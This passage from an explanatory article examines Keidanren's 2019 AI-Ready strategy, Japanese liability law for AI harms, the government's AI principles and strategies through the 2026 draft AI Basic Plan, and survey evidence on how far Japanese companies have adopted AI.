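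Under the general rule in Japan's Civil Code, the applicant would have to show that a company was negligent, that it infringed an interest the law protects, that she suffered damage, and that the negligence caused it. This is hard for an outsider to show. METI says even a company using such an AI will often be unable to spot bias in individual results, and an applicant usually sees only her own. The companies hold much of the evidence and may resist disclosing it as a trade secret.

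Under Japan's Product Liability Act, victims have to prove only that a defect in a product caused the harm, not that anyone was negligent. But the Act applies only to movable goods. A person hit by a defective warehouse robot could sue under it, since the software is part of the robot, but the rejected applicant could not use it against the maker of the screening software. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and member states have until December 2026 to put the change into national law.

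A contract between two companies can affect what compensation an injured third party may recover. In another of METI's hypothetical cases, an inspection company uses an AI that detects about 98% of foreign objects under certain conditions. The AI misses a cutter blade in a bag, and the blade injures a consumer. METI would judge the AI's accuracy partly by the contract between its developer and the inspection company, and partly by how well people normally do the same work. If the AI meets both standards, the developer is unlikely to be liable. The inspection company may also escape liability if it designed and ran the process properly. The consumer might still have a claim against the bag's manufacturer. METI's guidance does not bind the courts, which have decided few cases on AI.

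Keidanren proposed insurance, which can ensure that money is available after an accident. Ordinary liability insurance would only partly help victims, because it pays only if the insured company is liable, and the victim still has to establish that. Insurance that pays regardless of fault would help more. The outline does not specify which kind Keidanren wanted.

Accident investigations could supply the missing evidence. METI warned in August 2025 that the need for expert knowledge could make AI trials longer and delay redress. An independent investigator with access to the system could shorten these trials if victims could see the findings. A company that investigates itself and keeps the report private may improve its product, but that does not help the victim.

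Only the third answer, legal frameworks developed with government and users, could give outsiders new rights. Much depends on who counts as a user. The property company, not the applicant, uses the screening AI, so a discussion among industry, government and users could easily leave her out. Contracts are a good way for companies to divide costs between themselves, but the law has to protect other people.

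### Which risks did Keidanren name?

In the outline, Keidanren named the technical risks that AI results are hard to explain and that AI handles unfamiliar events poorly. It also mentioned accidents, unreliable data, and threats to privacy, security and human rights. It addressed bias only indirectly, by calling for fairness.

The most noticeable omission is that the 2019 outline, which contains plans to retrain engineers, does not mention that AI might eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions. In its May 2018 slides, Keidanren had listed labour, along with liability and rights, among the issues whose risks needed to be accurately recognised and controlled. It had also called for rapid legislation and asked how managers should approach legal "grey zones". The 2019 outline instead proposes exploring legal frameworks and drops the question about grey zones.

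The outline also does not discuss deliberate misuse, such as fraud or surveillance, or the power that a few AI suppliers might gain over their customers. The omission of supplier power is odd, because Kitano had warned the government's council in 2018 that Japanese companies could become dependent on foreign platforms. The outline does not cover copyright either, which Keidanren took up only in 2023, after generative AI had made it pressing.

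## How was it received, and have companies become AI-ready?

The Japanese government published its own AI strategy four months after Keidanren's. The two strategies had much in common, but the government did not adopt Keidanren's five levels for companies. There appears to have been little other direct reaction to Keidanren's strategy. Many companies have since begun using generative AI, but Tanabe, the Daiwa economist, concluded in July 2025 that many were still not AI-ready.

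### Government

On 29 March 2019, a council of ministers adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. They are based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles cover human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency.

Keidanren's five principles also include diversity and public understanding of AI, but the government's list protects people more directly. In its November 2019 summary, the Cabinet Office says that people should make the final decisions about using AI and that nobody should suffer unjust discrimination. It also says that nobody should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly or infringe sovereignty, a rule that Keidanren's outline doesn't include.

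The government's *AI Strategy 2019*, which ministers approved on 11 June, is closer to Keidanren's proposal:

| Subject | Keidanren, February 2019 | Government, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Japan can compete | Industries with physical workplaces and real-world data | "Real-world industries", such as medicine, farming and logistics |
| Trusted quality AI | Treat quality as an engineering problem; research explainable AI | Research on bias, explanation and quality checks, due by fiscal 2025 |
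| Inclusion | Use AI as a "technology for inclusion" | Develop "inclusion technology" and use it in smart cities |
| Education | AI literacy, double majors and accredited courses | The same, with annual targets |
| Companies | Five levels of readiness | No levels; support for small companies and start-ups |

The government also warned that Japanese hardware could become mere terminals for service platforms, much as Kitano had in May 2018. But its strategy is far more specific than Keidanren's outline. For example, all university and technical college students, about 500,000 graduates a year, were to learn basic mathematics, data science and AI, and about 250,000 were to learn to apply them in their own field. Most measures have a deadline and a responsible ministry.

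The government also estimated that Japan would need nominal productivity growth of over 6% a year for about ten years to match the labour productivity of the United States, Germany and France.

By October 2019, work had begun on one shared proposal, the accreditation of AI courses. The Cabinet Office (2019) reported that a panel from universities, technical colleges and industry was designing the scheme, with the basic level due to start in fiscal 2020. In a draft review from June 2020, the Cabinet Office judged that the first year of the government's strategy had gone roughly to plan. The review was a self-assessment of government measures and does not show whether companies had changed.

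### How much influence did Keidanren have?

Keidanren had already used the term "AI-Ready" in May 2018, at the first meeting of the council that drafted the Social Principles. The vision of an AI-Ready society was on the agenda at the council's second meeting and again in July. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the speakers on this item at the second meeting were Ataka, Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks and Takehiro Oya, a law professor at Keio University.

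This suggests that people from Keidanren's task force helped bring the term into government. It does not show that Keidanren's February 2019 strategy changed policy, because the council had already been using the term for months. The term also lost much of its importance in the government's strategy, where it appears in the ethics chapter, in a plan to establish the seven principles in Japan.

Some of the same people, most notably Kitano, worked on both Keidanren's strategy and the government's, so it is hard to tell whether an idea found in both started with Keidanren, the government's experts or Kitano himself. Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the government's AI experts, told ministers in March 2019 that he, Kitano and Professor Atsushi Shinjo had led the expert draft of the AI strategy. The Cabinet Office minutes also record that work on the draft had been under way since September 2018, five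 months before Keidanren published its proposal.

At the same meeting, the communications minister, Masatoshi Ishida, said the Social Principles built on his ministry's earlier principles for AI development. He also mentioned concerns that AI could reduce employment and widen inequality, which Keidanren had left out of its outline.

The communications ministry's expert council still called its document "AI utilization guidelines" in its final report of August 2019, against Keidanren's wishes.

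The Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the Prime Minister's office, also has a copy of Keidanren's outline on its website, labelled document 1-3. The name and date of the meeting it was for do not appear on the copy. It shows that the outline reached officials, but not what they did with it.

### Reaction outside government

The most visible response from another business group was the Chubu Economic Federation's adaptation of the scale in 2020.

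The Japan Association of New Economy criticised the government's strategy in April 2020, and much of what it said also applies to Keidanren's. The association wrote that the government had high ideals and large goals but needed measures that would change how companies invest and how individuals act. It suggested setting a target on the order of ¥100 trillion for the size of the AI industry, giving companies incentives to train AI specialists, and improving conditions for teachers. Keidanren's outline has no comparable target or incentives and does not deal with the supply of teachers.

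The term "AI-ready" became more popular after generative AI arrived. Tanabe writes that it first attracted attention around 2019, but that people only began to recognise its importance in concrete terms around mid-2025. In June 2025 the technology publication Nikkei xTECH began a series on "AI-Ready" data, about making company data usable by AI. This is only one of the four areas in Keidanren's table.

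### What changed in 2023?

Keidanren returned to the subject in two papers, published in June and October 2023. It kept all five principles, calling them "still universally applicable", but the goal was now the AI-powered stage.

In the June paper, Keidanren reproduced the guidelines for companies and promised to revise them when necessary, for example in response to generative AI. But the English text of its *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), published in October, contains no revised levels. The omission matters because generative AI weakens some of the scale's assumptions. In 2019, Keidanren expected a company to collect data and gain experience with outside partners before its employees used AI thoroughly. With a chatbot subscription, employees can start using AI on the first day, even if the company's data are disorganized.

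The larger change was in how Japan was supposed to compete. In 2019, Keidanren had concentrated on using AI in physical industries. In 2023 it still wanted Japan to become a leading user, but it also considered it essential for Japan to develop its own models. It admitted that Japan was far behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other AI products depend. It gave several reasons for trying anyway:

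- Most generative models had learned mainly from English data, which limited their usefulness in Japan.
- Relying on other countries' models was a risk to economic security.
- A country without its own models would have less say in international rules.

Keidanren therefore asked the government to help obtain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and to fund computing and research. It also wanted a large, high-quality Japanese-language database. These requests are much more concrete than those of 2019, but Keidanren still gave no budget or target, and it did not explain how a Japanese model would catch up with foreign ones whose developers already had more data and computing power.

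Keidanren also changed its list of Japanese strengths, keeping manufacturing quality and real-world data and adding games, anime and manga. This made copyright a central issue. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows companies to use protected works without permission for data analysis, including AI training, unless the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

A developer that wants to train an image generator on thousands of manga pages, for example, needs to know when the harm to the artists becomes unreasonable. Keidanren asked the government to clarify this with more examples. It wanted rights holders to receive suitable profits, but it also wanted any new right to opt out of training not to burden developers excessively. These aims conflict if artists want to refuse or charge high fees, and Keidanren did not say whose interests should come first.

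Keidanren went further on regulation than it had in 2019. It wrote that uses of AI affecting human life, human rights or society at a fundamental level need appropriate regulation, but that other uses should not be restricted excessively. It also wanted governance to be flexible, with room for voluntary efforts and non-binding rules. This approach would give good grounds for regulating the AI that rejected a woman's rental application, while an AI that sorts invoices would probably not need special rules. Keidanren did not specify who would decide which uses to regulate, or what remedies people would have.

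The October paper also filled some gaps in the 2019 outline. Keidanren wanted to stop dominant AI companies from abusing their bargaining position. It discussed retraining workers and moving them into growing industries, but still did not estimate how many jobs AI might eliminate. Keidanren worried that relying on AI could weaken people's thinking skills, and wanted schools to agree on when pupils should use AI.

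Finally, Keidanren called for a central "command center" and a comprehensive national strategy. It warned against a superficial strategy that merely collected ministries' existing projects. Anzai had assured ministers in 2019 that the expert draft was not such a collection.

### The AI law and the AI Basic Plan

Japan has since moved in much the same direction. Its parliament passed a law on AI research, development and use in May 2025, and the AI Strategy Council (2025) discussed the next steps on 2 June. In July, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, described the policy in Cabinet Office slides, including a stronger command centre, a basic plan for AI, and national guidelines with which businesses would cooperate. The guidelines would follow the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for advanced AI. The state would also investigate problems and give companies and the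 public guidance and advice.

This closely resembles what Keidanren requested in 2023, particularly the command centre, overall plan and consistency with other countries. It is less clear whether the policy provides the regulation Keidanren wanted for uses affecting human rights. Guidance could lead a property company to test its screening AI for bias, but it would not by itself give a rejected applicant a right to compensation.

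The government's AI Strategy Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 to discuss the plan and guidelines that the law requires. A week later, an expert panel met under Yutaka Matsuo, who had suggested in 2018 that Japan might already have lost in AI. The Cabinet Office lists Kitano, by then a chief technology fellow at Sony Group, among the panel's members.

When the government invited comments on a draft AI Basic Plan in June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that it had less than a week to respond. It asked for about a month, arguing that the government could not transform all of society with AI without working with industry.

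Keidanren's old argument about Japanese workplaces is also still in use. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office said it wanted to turn the strength of Japan's workplaces into an ability to put AI into practice. It prioritized AI for particular industries and "physical AI", which operates in the physical world, for example in robots. It also wanted the use of AI in workplaces to produce better data, which would support further use. Kitano had described a similar cycle in 2018. The government was still trying to start it eight years later, which suggests that skilled workplaces had not been enough to do so.

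### Have companies become AI-ready?

The best figures on adoption come from IPA's survey for fiscal 2024, which Tanabe uses in her report. About 75% of companies with more than 1,000 employees had adopted generative AI, including trials, while about 80% of companies with 100 employees or fewer had no plans to adopt it. Tanabe does not give the number of companies in each group, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are.

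Because adoption differs by company size, an overall adoption rate depends heavily on which companies answer. Suppose a survey covers 100 large companies and 900 small ones. If 75% of the large companies have adopted generative AI, 80% of the small ones have no plans to, and the other 20% have all adopted it, then 75 + 180 = 255 companies have adopted it, or 25.5%. With 500 companies of each size, the same rates would give 47.5%. A survey of large companies could therefore make Japan look much readier than it is.

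IPA also asked the adopters how they used generative AI. Many said that individuals or departments were trying it out, or that individuals used it for work, but few said that it was part of a department's work processes. Keidanren's idea of readiness involves the whole company, so Tanabe reasonably concludes that many adopters were not yet AI-ready.

Many Japanese companies also said that they had trouble finding suitable people to manage and share data, or lacked a data management system. Many reported that digital transformation had lowered costs or sped up delivery, but few reported more satisfied customers or a larger market share. IPA's 2026 report suggests that this pattern has continued.

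Tanabe blames unclear goals, the lack of a company-wide strategy, and slow progress in training people and changing company culture. She recommends that directors understand what being AI-ready involves from the time they introduce AI. She also wants the government to support small companies with technology, training and information. This is sensible, because a company with 30 employees may have nobody who can choose an AI tool, let alone build one.

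### Why adoption does not give a company's level

These figures don't show where companies fall on Keidanren's scale. A retailer, for example, could buy chatbot subscriptions for its office staff, who use them to write emails, while its old systems still take months to produce usable sales data and its directors have no plans for AI. It would count as an adopter of generative AI, but its management and systems would both be at level 1.

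A parts manufacturer without generative AI would count as a non-adopter in a survey of generative AI, even if its own engineers had built a system that finds defects in product photographs, its workflows existed as data, and its directors had made AI part of their strategy. Such a manufacturer would be near level 3 in several areas.

A survey of companies' AI-readiness levels would have to cover management, specialists, employees, and systems and data separately. It would also need exact thresholds, which Keidanren's table lacks, and would have to be repeated with the same companies to show whether they had moved up.

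Even a rise in companies' AI-readiness levels would not show that Keidanren's strategy caused it. Tanabe points to other changes since 2019, including the government's push for digital technology after the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A company might have bought AI tools for either reason without seeing Keidanren's table.

One way to test the strategy's effect would be to compare companies that used the table with others of the same size and industry that did not, checking their data, skills and use of AI before and afterwards. This would be better than comparing Keidanren's members with other companies, because its members are mostly large and large companies adopt AI more often anyway. However, companies that chose to use the table might already have been more interested in AI. The IPA survey was not designed to compare companies that used the table with those that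 did not, so its results cannot show how much the strategy helped.
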